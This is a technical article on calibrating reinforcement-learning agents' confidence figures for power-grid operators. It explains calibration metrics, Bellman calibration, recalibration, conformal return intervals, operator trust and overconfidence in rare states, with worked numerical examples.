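# Calibration of Reinforcement-Learning Agents' Confidence and Its Effect on Operator Reliance

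## Calibrated confidence and how an operator uses it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A trained agent can run a system by itself or advise the person who runs it. For example, when a transmission line in a power grid is close to its limit, the agent might recommend a switching action that would reroute some of the current, and the screen might show "90% confidence" next to the recommendation. The operator can follow the recommendation, change it or reject it. Whether the confidence figure helps depends on whether recommendations marked 90% succeed nine times in ten, and on how operators respond to the figure. Researchers mostly study these two questions separately.

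Similar systems already exist. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that monitors the live grid, takes under three seconds to suggest changes to how the lines connect, and leaves the operator to confirm one of them. The GridOptions tool already recommends such changes in a real control room, though it finds them by optimisation rather than reinforcement learning, and it shows the operator several plans with their advantages and drawbacks. It does not show a confidence figure. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, who include staff of the grid companies TenneT and RTE, write that the tool still needs a way to quantify its uncertainty, both to test the models and to give operators grounds for adequate trust.

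### States, actions and values on a power grid

The *state* is the situation the agent faces at one moment. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained agents on a standard test grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and five generators. Agents given only the load on each line as the state eventually did as well as agents given every available measurement, and they learned faster. An *action* is one thing the agent can do in a state. On this grid, it might disconnect a line or move a line from one busbar (a metal bar inside a substation to which lines connect) to another. Even this small grid allows 405 such actions, or 203 without mirror-image duplicates. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

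Zetto and colleagues tried six ways of computing the reward, and one of the simplest worked best: a two-valued signal for whether the grid survives. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from now on, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *value* of a state is the return to expect from it if the agent keeps to its policy $\pi$. An action has a value too, namely the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and keeping to the policy afterwards:

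$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

None of these quantities is a measure of confidence, and neither is the overall score that such experiments produce. The best agent that Zetto and colleagues trained kept the grid running for 98.43% of the 8,064 time steps on average, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. Because that score covers many whole runs, an operator can learn little from it about a single recommendation.

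### Where the 90% could come from

An agent's confidence figure can come from at least six sources: the policy's action probabilities, its value estimates, a predicted distribution of returns, disagreement among several trained models, simulated rollouts, and, if the agent runs on a language model, the confidence expressed in the model's output. These sources measure different things, and the easiest to get are not probabilities of success.

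Many policies choose actions at random, with a probability for each. The probability of the chosen action measures the policy's preference for it over the other options, so it can mislead an operator if it is displayed as confidence that the action will work. If two switching actions are equally good, a well-trained policy may pick each half the time, and the screen would show 50% for an action that almost never fails. If every action would end in a blackout, the policy can still put 99% on one of them.

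Paul (2026), in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, reports an agent whose confidence was far below its success rate. The agent chose among 729 ways of setting up a language model for a task, which differed in the prompt, the amount of retrieved text and the number of checks. Paul tested two learning rules over 240 tasks. Confidence was the choice probability for one rule and, for the other, the value estimates rescaled to add up to 1. Under both rules confidence averaged 0.0014, while the tasks succeeded 64% and 58% of the time. Because the 729 numbers have to add up to 1, each stays near 1/729, or 0.0014, until the agent has learned strong preferences. A system that called in a human whenever confidence was low would have done so for practically every task.

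Some researchers use the spread of the whole action distribution instead. *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* (2025) defines an agent's confidence as $1 - H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$, where $H$ is the entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, and is highest when the policy gives every action equal probability. It then averages this with a similar figure from a model of the reward. This measure seems a reasonable signal of how much feedback a learning agent still needs, but it has the same problem with ties when used to advise an operator. If the grid allows exactly two actions and both are safe, a policy that gives them equal probability has a confidence of zero.

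Value estimates come in units of reward, and converting them to a percentage requires an assumption that is often false. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every step the grid survives, with $\gamma = 0.99$, so that a grid which never fails is worth 100. A value of 80 could then mean an 80% chance of running forever and a 20% chance of immediate collapse, or it could mean certain collapse after about 160 steps. The action with the higher value can even be the less safe one. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) built a small world in which an agent loses a point per step, gains ten at the goal, and can go either along a windy cliff edge, where a gust may knock it off, or by a safe detour. The cliff path has a value of 4.8 and the detour a value of 4.

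An action's value is a probability of success only when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. Even then, the value assumes that the agent's policy also makes all the later choices. If the operator follows one recommendation with a 90% estimate and rejects the next two, that estimate no longer applies.

An agent can also learn the whole distribution of returns instead of its average, usually as a list of quantiles, the levels below which 10%, 20% and so on of returns should fall. If success means a return above some threshold, the share of the predicted distribution above the threshold is a real estimate of the chance of success. The width of the distribution is meant to measure *aleatoric uncertainty*, the part that comes from chance in the environment, such as a change in the wind, and that no amount of training data removes. Disagreement among several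 separately trained models measures *epistemic uncertainty*, the part that comes from the agent's lack of knowledge and that more data can reduce. Clements and colleagues write $y_i(\theta)$ for the $i$-th quantile that a network with parameters $\theta$ predicts, and split the total variance into two terms:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i)\big], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta(y_i)\big]$$

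Suppose two networks each predict three quantiles for the number of hours the grid will hold. If both predict 2, 6 and 10, all the variance is aleatoric, because each network predicts a range of outcomes and the two ranges are the same. If one predicts 10, 10 and 10 and the other 2, 2 and 2, all the variance is epistemic, because it comes only from the difference between the networks.

A single network cannot separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. In a state unlike anything in its training data, its quantiles may lie far apart only because no data has constrained them, so ignorance can be mistaken for randomness. Clements and colleagues proved that the spread of a single network's quantiles is a biased estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. In their cliff world, an agent that relied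 on this spread took longer to settle on the detour and fell more often while learning than an agent that compared two networks. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) applies the same separation to an explicit ensemble of agents.

An operator should care about the source of an agent's uncertainty because the remedies differ. Changeable weather calls for a plan with some margin, whereas an agent that has never met a state like the current one calls for a full simulation or a colleague's opinion. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an ambiguous request is a reason for a language-model agent to ask the user, while a missing fact is a reason to look it up or hand the task over. A 90% confidence figure alone doesn't show which source of uncertainty is present.

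Simulated rollouts come closest to what the operator wants to know. For example, the agent applies the recommended action in a simulator, simulates what follows 100 times with different wind and demand, and reports that 90 runs ended well. With 100 runs, the standard error of that figure is about three percentage points. Errors in the simulator add further uncertainty, which nobody can measure from the runs alone. The basic agent in Zetto and colleagues' experiments uses a tree search that examines up to 250 simulated continuations per decision. Such a search usually concentrates on branches that look promising, so the share of surviving branches would tend to overstate the chance of success.

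Finally, a language model can write that it is 90% sure. It produces this sentence in the same way as any other text, so only a comparison with outcomes can show whether the number means anything. The evidence Lin and colleagues collect is mixed. Sufficiently large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions under suitable prompts, but further training on human feedback can make their reports less reliable and more overconfident.

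### Calibration and discrimination

Somebody first has to fix what counts as success, and by when. Let it be that no line exceeds its limit in the next hour. Write $c$ for the stated confidence, and let $Y$ be 1 if the recommendation succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent is *calibrated* if

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every figure $p$ that it reports. If the success rate is lower than the figure, the agent is overconfident, and if it is higher, underconfident. (For predicted returns, as opposed to yes-or-no outcomes, theorists use a relative of this condition called Bellman calibration.)

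To check the condition, an analyst sorts past recommendations into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its success rate. A *reliability diagram* plots one against the other: a calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident agent's points lie below it. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ recommendations in $M$ bins, of which bin $m$ holds $n_m$,

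$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the bin's success rate and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ its average stated confidence.

Suppose the grid agent has made 100 recommendations. It gave 80 of them a confidence of 90%, and 72 of those (90%) succeeded. It gave the other 20 a confidence of 60%, and 8 of those (40%) succeeded. The gap between confidence and success rate is 0 in the first bin and 0.20 in the second, so the ECE is $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.04$. Paul's agent had an ECE of 0.607, roughly equal to its success rate, because its stated confidence was close to zero.

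The agent is badly overconfident when it is unsure, but its ECE is only 0.04 because ECE is an average. Averaging can hide the same problem on a larger scale in states the agent rarely meets. Lin and colleagues point out that ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If 50 recommendations at 90% confidence succeed 80% of the time and 50 at 60% succeed 70% of the time, two bins give an ECE of 0.10, while one large bin gives 0 because the errors cancel. Small bins are also noisy. An agent whose recommendations at 60% confidence really do succeed 60% of the time would still have 8 or fewer successes in 20 about one time in eighteen.

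All of this requires recorded outcomes. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024) trained an agent with advice from a language model. They concluded that they could not evaluate calibration in their setting because an agent that learns by trial and error has no dataset of observed frequencies. That limitation seems to come more from their set-up than from reinforcement learning. Paul logged a confidence and an outcome for each of 240 tasks and computed the calibration error from those.

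Calibration is also not enough, because an agent that always reports its average success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an operator choose when to intervene. Suppose a second agent attaches 80% confidence to each of the same 100 recommendations. Since 80 of them succeed, its ECE is 0, which is better than the first agent's. If the operator has time to check 20 recommendations in a full simulation before acting, with the first agent she checks the 20 marked 60% and catches 12 of the 20 failures. With the second, she has to pick at random and catches 4 on average.

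The second agent's stated confidence lacks *discrimination*, the ability to separate recommendations that succeed from those that fail. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The first agent's AUROC is 0.75 and the second's is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

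The *Brier score* takes in both properties at once. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - Y_i)^2$$

The first agent scores 0.128 and the second 0.160, the reverse of their order on ECE. A standard decomposition explains the reversal. The score equals a miscalibration term, minus a term for how far the success rates at the different confidence levels lie from the overall rate, plus a term that depends only on the overall rate. For the first agent that is $0.008 - 0.040 + 0.160$, and for the second it is $0 - 0 + 0.160$. Displaying 40% whenever the first agent reports 60% would remove the 0.008 without retraining. Relabelling cannot improve the second agent's score, because that agent always reports the same confidence.

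### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

*Trust* is the attitude that an automated agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition comes from Lee and See (2004), *Trust in Automation*, and Rehman (2026) adopts it in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. *Reliance* is the act of following the agent's recommendation. According to *Trust in Automation*, trust guides reliance most where complexity and unexpected situations make a full understanding of the system impractical, as in a control room. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) list workload and risk alongside trust as influences on whether people use automation. For example, an operator with six alarms sounding may follow advice she distrusts because she has no time to work out her own.

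Parasuraman and Riley also popularised two terms for inappropriate reliance. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, and *disuse* is the rejection of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

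Both terms originally described habits, but when applied to single recommendations, they refer to two of the four cells below. The counts come from the first grid agent, assuming the operator follows every recommendation marked 90% and rejects every one marked 60%.

| | Operator follows | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Appropriate reliance: 72 | Disuse: 8 |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Misuse: 8 | Appropriate rejection: 12 |

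Whether that is sensible depends on how well the operator's own plans would do. Suppose they would succeed half the time. If she takes the 60% at face value, she follows all 100 recommendations, with 80 successes, 20 misuses and no disuse. If she knows from experience that "60%" means 40%, she rejects the 20 recommendations marked 60% and uses her own plans instead. This raises the expected total to 82, two more than if she had believed the agent's overconfident estimate.

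The four cells are harder to fill in practice than in theory. When an operator rejects a recommendation, nobody observes what would have happened if they had followed it, so researchers need a simulator or a task with known correct answers to count disuse. Operators can also modify some advice, as Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe, and a modified plan fits none of the four cells.

"Calibration" has a second meaning in research on operators. An agent's calibration is how well its stated confidence matches the outcomes, while *trust calibration* is how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. Either can be good while the other is bad. If an agent is right only 40% of the time when it reports 60% confidence, an operator who reads "60%" as 40% has well-calibrated trust in a miscalibrated agent. A newcomer who ignores every confidence figure may have poorly calibrated trust, even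 when the figures match the outcomes exactly.

An operator whose trust is calibrated can still err on single recommendations. The experienced operator in the example knows precisely how often each label is right, yet she follows 8 wrong recommendations and rejects 8 right ones because nothing on the screen distinguishes them from others with the same label. To remove those errors, the agent would have to discriminate better between right and wrong recommendations, and changing her attitude would not give it that ability. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) therefore sets too strong a standard for single recommendations when it describes calibrated trust as an exact match with the system's capabilities and performance, shown by the absence of both misuse and disuse.

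Questionnaires are also complicated by the fact that people can be wrong about their own trust. Rehman asked 342 AI users in South Korea to rate a system of their choice. Those who trusted it more were also more likely to say that their trust matched its performance (a standardised coefficient of 0.63), and those who said so reported relying on it more (0.60). Rehman did not measure how well any of the systems performed, and says that the survey captures perceived calibration, which a person who trusts a bad system far too much can report as readily as anyone else.

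## Theory: measuring calibration when outcomes unfold over many steps

The reliability diagram and the ECE need predictions paired with known outcomes. These pairs are easy to collect when success means that no line exceeds its limit in the next hour. But an agent's value estimates predict the return, which may build up over thousands of steps, and this causes several problems for the usual check.

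If a task has no final step, no log can contain the full return. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards after the first 100 steps still carry 37% of the total weight. The return also depends on every later action, so if the operator stopped following the agent halfway, a bad outcome doesn't show that the prediction was wrong. Most logs come from a different policy, such as the control-room staff or an older controller, and the agent's decisions would have led to other outcomes. Returns that start close together also share most of their rewards. Those from 10:00 and 10:05 share nearly all of them, so a thousand logged states contain far fewer than a thousand independent outcomes.

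### Tasks with a recorded ending

The usual check needs little change if a task ends and somebody records whether it succeeded. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, compare the confidence at each step with the final result. With $h_t$ for everything the agent has observed and done up to step $t$, $f(h_t)$ for its confidence and $Y$ for final success, their sequential Brier score is

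$$\mathrm{BS}_t = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h_t) - Y)^2\big]$$

The confidence that minimises this score is the probability of success given the history so far. When the only reward is an undiscounted 1 for success, that probability is also the policy's value, so methods for learning values can also train a confidence estimate. For example, temporal-difference learning trains the confidence at each step to match the confidence at the next step, and uses the recorded result only at the last step. On robot-control tasks, estimates trained this way had better sequential Brier scores than estimates trained directly on the final result.

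The recorded results are essential because action probabilities alone can mislead when the choice of action doesn't matter. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of a robot arm moving with an empty gripper. Opening or closing the gripper makes no difference, so the policy may be very unsure which to do even when the run is going well. Still, after training on recorded results, confidence estimates that used only action probabilities were competitive with estimates that used the network's internal features.

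This kind of calibration is an average over the histories that the policy produces when no operator overrides it.

### Bellman calibration

A power grid has no final step, so there is no result to wait for. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a check that needs only single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. It starts from the Bellman equation, which the true value function $v_0$ of a policy $\pi$ satisfies in every state:

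$$v_0(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R + \gamma v_0(S') \mid S = s]$$

In words, a state is worth the next reward plus the discounted worth of the state that follows. Testing a predictor against this equation state by state is impractical, because a large system almost never returns to exactly the same state. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore group states by their predicted value. A predictor $v$ is *Bellman calibrated* if

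$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R + \gamma v(S') \mid v(S)]$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent assigns a value of 10 to some group of states, the next reward plus 0.9 times the next predicted value must average 10 across that group. The squared calibration error is the mean squared violation of this condition, where $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the data:

$$\mathrm{Cal}^2(v) = \mathbb{E}_\rho\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R + \gamma v(S') - v(S) \mid v(S)]\big)^2\Big]$$

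The inner average runs over all states with the same prediction, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In a simple example, the weather on a grid is either calm or stormy and never changes. The agent earns 1.5 per step in calm weather and 0.5 per step in a storm. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true values are $1.5/(1-0.9) = 15$ and $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$, but the predictor gives 10 for both.

| | Calm | Storm |
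|---|---|---|
| Predicted value | 10 | 10 |
| Next reward | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Next reward + 0.9 × next prediction | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| True value | 15 | 5 |

If the two states are equally common, the targets in the third row average 10 and the calibration error is zero. Yet the prediction is 5 too high in every storm and 5 too low in calm weather.

Calibration also depends on the mix of states. If storms make up 80% of the data, the average target is $0.2 \times 10.5 + 0.8 \times 9.5 = 9.7$, and the calibration error is 0.3. The true values now average 7, so the prediction of 10 is 3 too high on average. This long-run error is ten times the one-step error because the same gap recurs at every later step, and the discounted sum multiplies it by $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor would be 100. A Bellman calibration error is therefore not comparable with an ECE, and it does not measure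 the typical size of the mistake in a prediction.

### Using a log from another policy

The condition concerns what happens under the agent's policy $\pi$, but the transitions usually come from some other policy $b$. Van der Laan and Kallus correct for the difference with a *doubly robust target*:

$$\hat Y = \sum_a \pi(a \mid S)\,\hat q(S,a) + \hat w(A \mid S)\,\big[R + \gamma v(S') - \hat q(S,A)\big]$$

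Here $\hat q$ is a model's estimate of the reward plus discounted next value after each action, and $\hat w$ estimates $\pi(A \mid S)/b(A \mid S)$, the agent's probability of choosing the logged action divided by the old controller's. Suppose the old controller rerouted current in 25% of cases and waited in 75%, while the agent would do the reverse. The average target is 10 after rerouting and 6 after waiting. The correct value for the agent is $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 6 = 9$, but the plain average of the log is 7. If $\hat q$ is 8 for both actions, the weights of 3 and 1/3 correct this, giving $8 + 0.25 \times 3 \times 2 - 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = 9$. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the corrections average zero and the result is still 9. The target is biased only if both are wrong, and the bias then depends on the product of their errors.

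Neither part helps if the old controller never rerouted. The weight would require dividing by zero, leaving only the model's prediction, with no data to correct it. The theory excludes this case by assuming that the weights are bounded.

Estimating the squared error by squaring noisy gaps gives a positive number even for a perfectly calibrated predictor. The noise averages out if each transition's gap is instead multiplied by the gap that a curve fitted without that transition predicts for it.

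### Recalibrating the predictions

*Recalibration* leaves the trained agent as it is and changes the numbers it reports, using a map fitted to held-out data. For classifiers, common maps are a logistic curve (Platt scaling), a separate value for each bin (histogram binning) and a non-decreasing step function (isotonic regression). The histogram version for values, Iterated Bellman Calibration, works as follows:

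1. Set aside transitions that played no part in training the predictor or in fitting $\hat q$ and $\hat w$.
2. Sort their states into bins by the original prediction, and keep these bins fixed.
3. Compute the doubly robust target for each transition, using the current predictions for the next states.
4. Give all states in a bin the bin's average target as their new prediction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

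One round is not enough because the targets contain predictions. On the grid with 80% storms, both kinds of weather share a bin, and their common prediction falls from 10 to 9.7 after one round and 9.43 after two. It is still about 8 after ten rounds and eventually approaches 7.

The final prediction of 7 is better overall, with a root-mean-square error of 4 instead of 5. In storms it is now only 2 too high, but in calm weather it has gone from 5 too low to 8 too low. A guarantee that holds on average allows recalibration to make the prediction worse in one of the two states, as it does here.

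For the histogram version, van der Laan and Kallus prove that the calibration error falls roughly as $\sqrt{(B/n)\log(n/B)}$ with $n$ transitions and $B$ bins, apart from errors in the doubly robust target and from stopping too early. Their analysis suggests using about $n^{1/3}$ bins, which is 10 for 1,000 transitions. Unlike much of the earlier theory, the proof does not assume that the predictor could represent the true value function. It assumes bounded rewards and predictions, a reasonably stable $\hat q$, and transitions drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Transitions in a control-room log are not fully independent, because each state depends on the one before.

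In practice, they recommend a hybrid that fits one isotonic regression to choose the bins and then follows the steps above. Refitting the regression in every round can change the bins, and the guarantee on value error then no longer applies.

### Error that recalibration cannot remove

A calibrated predictor may still be a poor one, as the two kinds of weather show. The *calibration-refinement bound* separates the two sources of error. With $\|\cdot\|$ for the root mean square over the states in the data,

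$$\|\hat v - v_0\| \le \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\Big\{\mathrm{Cal}(\hat v) + \min_\theta \|\theta(\hat v) - v_0\|\Big\}$$

The second term in the braces is the *refinement error*, which remains after the best possible relabelling $\theta$ of the original predictions. It measures the information lost when the predictor reduces a whole state to one number. The constant $C$ is 1 if the policy preserves the distribution of states in the data, and it grows if the policy moves towards states that the data rarely cover. The bound assumes that $C$ is finite.

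If the weather conditions are equally common, the calibration error is 0 and the refinement error is 5, because relabelling cannot assign different values to states with the same prediction. The bound is then $10 \times (0 + 5) = 50$, while the actual error is 5. The bound is therefore useful for finding the sources of error but too loose to show operators.

The experiments mostly support this account. Recalibration helped when a predictor ranked states well but had the wrong scale. In a simulation where the rewards changed after training, a map fitted to only 100 recent observations cut the mean squared value error by about 37%. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the hybrid method lowered the calibration error of a well-trained predictor by more than a fifth but barely changed its accuracy. Purely linear or isotonic maps did not improve that predictor's calibration and could make it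 worse.

*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026) addresses the refinement error by grouping states differently. The method first runs the agent's policy briefly and trains a second model to predict the predictor's error in each state. It then puts states with similar predicted errors in the same bin and adds a correction to each bin. In the weather example, the second model would learn a one-step error of +0.5 in calm weather and −0.5 in storms, so the two states would go in separate bins and the corrected values would converge to 15 and 5. On a synthetic problem, a customer-relations simulator and three robot tasks, the method reduced the predictor's error every time, including where ordinary Bellman calibration had increased it.

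The guarantee again holds on average over states, and it depends on how accurate the error model is. It also requires running the agent for a while, which for a power grid probably means using a simulator.

### When calibration improves and accuracy gets worse

In August 2026, *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) applied the same approach to recalibrate *occupancy ratios*. An occupancy ratio compares how often the agent's policy would reach a given state and action, counting later visits less, with how often they occur in the log. If an action during a storm makes up 10% of the log but would make up 20% under the agent's policy, its ratio is 2. Weighting the logged rewards by these ratios gives an estimate of the policy's overall value.

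The ratios have a consistency condition of their own, because every visit to a state is either a start or a move from an earlier state. The ratios are calibrated if they satisfy this condition on average among cases with the same estimated ratio. The method brings the ratios closer to satisfying the condition by finding a non-decreasing map, which never reverses their order.

The test used D4RL, a standard collection of logged data from simulated robots, with 12 pairs of dataset and policy and four ways of estimating the ratios. The mean error in the policy's value fell from 2.99 to 0.710. The error fell in 11 of the 12 pairs and rose in the other, Hopper-medium, from 1.02 to 1.22. The mean somewhat overstates the typical improvement, because nearly three quarters of the total came from one pair, HalfCheetah-expert, where the error dropped from 20.1 to 0.179. Several other pairs barely changed.

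One of the four estimators, neural FORE, got worse:

| Estimator | Calibration error, before → after | Value error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Neural FORE | 63.9 → 0.238 | 0.465 → 1.03 |
| DualDICE | 0.308 → 0.0686 | 1.90 → 0.495 |
| SCOPE-RL MWL | 0.228 → 0.113 | 0.685 → 0.579 |
| NeuralDICE | 0.0633 → 0.0608 | 8.91 → 0.741 |

Before recalibration, Neural FORE had by far the worst calibration error of the four estimators and the best value error. Recalibration reduced its calibration error by more than 99%, but its value error became the largest of the four. NeuralDICE's calibration error hardly changed, while its value error fell by a factor of twelve. Calibration error is evidently a poor guide to which estimator is more accurate, or even to whether a particular estimator has improved.

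The theory allows for this. A calibration-refinement bound also holds for the ratios, but it only limits the total error and doesn't guarantee that the total falls whenever the calibration error does. Errors in uncalibrated ratios may also happen to cancel when the ratios multiply the rewards, and recalibration can undo that cancellation. The experiment can't show whether this happened to neural FORE. The uncalibrated estimate also came from one model, while the recalibrated one was the median of ten models trained on different parts of the data, so some of the gains, NeuralDICE's in particular, may come from the median.

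The effect of recalibration also depended on coverage. When a few logged cases received most of the weight, leaving an effective sample size below a tenth of the log's actual size, recalibration increased the mean value error by 16.8%. When the effective sample size was at least half the log's size, recalibration reduced the error by 80.8%. The guarantees assume independent transitions and adequate coverage, and they apply to averages over the logged states and actions. The test measures value error for a policy as a whole, so a lower error doesn't establish that predictions for individual states improved.

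### Quantile calibration of a learned environment model

Some agents learn a model of the environment and plan with it, and their forecasts are easier to check because the next state soon arrives. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought quantile calibration to such models. For a continuous quantity like the load on a line, let $F_{s,a}$ be the model's cumulative distribution for the next value after action $a$ in state $s$. The model is calibrated if

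$$\Pr\big(S' \le F_{S,A}^{-1}(p)\big) = p$$

for every level $p$ between 0 and 1. The real load should lie below the model's 90th percentile 90% of the time, for example.

To recalibrate the model, an analyst takes held-out transitions and records the percentile of the forecast at which each actual next state fell. The analyst then fits a curve that maps each stated percentile to the observed frequency of outcomes below it. If only 75% of the actual loads fell below the stated 90th percentile, the load forecast at that percentile becomes the 75th percentile, and the new 90th percentile is higher.

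Malik and colleagues tested recalibration on stock orders for the 100 best-selling products of a supermarket chain in Ecuador. Planning with the recalibrated demand model reduced the sum of wasted goods and unmet demand from 20,506 to 16,793 units. Waste more than doubled, but unmet demand nearly halved.

They also prove that, in environments with discrete states, a policy has the same value under a calibrated model as in the real environment. "Value" here means an average over the states that the policy visits in the long run. This is a weak guarantee for anyone who needs advice about the current state. For example, if lines are overloaded in 5% of hours, even a model that always predicts a 5% risk, whatever the operator does, satisfies it.

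Malik and colleagues recognise that a calibrated model can be useless, so they also want forecasts to be sharp, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. They still argue that calibration matters much more than sharpness in reinforcement learning. That seems doubtful for an agent whose main job is to rank actions, and they concede that an uncalibrated model may work well if it ranks actions correctly. Benechehab, Attia El Hili and colleagues (2024) later tested language models as environment models in *Zero-Shot Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Large Language Models*. The best-calibrated variant of their method had larger prediction errors than a less calibrated one.

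Calibration one step ahead also doesn't guarantee calibration many steps ahead. Suppose the load rises or falls by one unit each hour, and the model gives each direction a 50% chance. If a heatwave or a cold spell fixes the direction for the whole day, half of all days end 24 units up. The model is calibrated for each hour, but a rollout that draws every hour independently reaches +24 about once in 17 million days. The simulated rollouts that come closest to answering an operator's question can therefore be badly overconfident even when the forecast for every step is calibrated.

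### Conformal intervals for returns

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to put an interval around a new prediction. If 90% of earlier predictions were within 10 units of the outcome, the next prediction plus or minus 10 should contain its outcome with about 90% probability. The method works for any predictor but requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive states of a controlled system are not exchangeable, and the returns needed to compute past errors may be unknown.

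Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, replace the unknown return with a *pseudo-return*. It consists of $k$ observed rewards and a random draw $\tilde G$ from a learned distribution for everything after them:

$$\tilde G^{(k)}(S_t) = \sum_{h=0}^{k-1}\gamma^h R_{t+h} + \gamma^k\,\tilde G(S_{t+k})$$

They then sample states at random from the held-out data, favouring those that resemble the states the agent will face. Random sampling weakens the dependence between neighbouring states. They set the half-width $q$ so that 90% of the gaps between pseudo-return and predicted value are no larger than $q$, and the interval for a new state $s$ is $\hat v(s) \pm q$. Repeating the sampling and combining the intervals makes the result less dependent on any one draw.

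With unlimited calibration data, the probability that the interval contains the true return is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{mean error of the sampling weights}) - \sqrt{2L\gamma^k W}$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the intended coverage, $L$ bounds the density of the returns, and $W$ is the expected error of the learned return distribution in its worst state. Observing more real rewards shrinks the last term, but slowly if the agent looks far ahead. Seven steps more than halve it when $\gamma$ is 0.8, whereas halving it takes 138 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the log comes from another policy, a long $k$ also makes the weights unreliable, because they multiply over all $k$ actions.

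The result assumes a fixed policy and an environment whose rules do not change over time. If the logs come from another policy, that policy must also give every action some minimum probability. The result also assumes that the return has a bounded density, which restricts its use in safety problems, since a return with only two possible values, such as "the grid survived" and "blackout", has no density. In two simulated problems with $\gamma = 0.8$, Gan and colleagues found coverage close to the intended 90%. Intervals taken directly from the learned return distribution contained the return too rarely.

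Coverage is again an average over states, and the interval has the same half-width in every state. If nine states in ten are calm and the interval always contains the return in those, it can miss the return in every stormy state and still reach 90% coverage. Gan and colleagues point out that their procedure also works with other error measures, including ones based on predicted quantiles. Such measures would let the interval widen where the agent predicts a larger spread, but the guaranteed 90% would still be an average over calm and stormy states.

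## Theory: overconfidence and confidence collapse in rare states

An agent can satisfy a calibration guarantee that holds on average and still be badly miscalibrated in *rare states*, those it rarely or never encountered in training or testing. It may be overconfident there, or it may undergo *confidence collapse*, in which its confidence becomes low across many states where it is still usually right.

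### How an average hides rare states

Suppose a grid agent reports 95% confidence on each of 10,000 recommendations, and 100 of them concern rare states.

| | Recommendations | Successes | Success rate | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common states | 9,900 | 9,460 | 95.6% | 95% |
| Rare states | 100 | 40 | 40% | 95% |
| All states | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% | 95% |

All the recommendations fall in one bin, whose average confidence equals its success rate, so the ECE is zero. But in the rare states, the agent is overconfident by 55 percentage points. Putting those states in their own bin raises the ECE only to 0.011, because that bin carries 1% of the weight. An analyst therefore has to report the rare-state gap separately.

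Recalibration cannot close the gap either, because the agent reports the same confidence in both kinds of state. It needs another signal to distinguish them.

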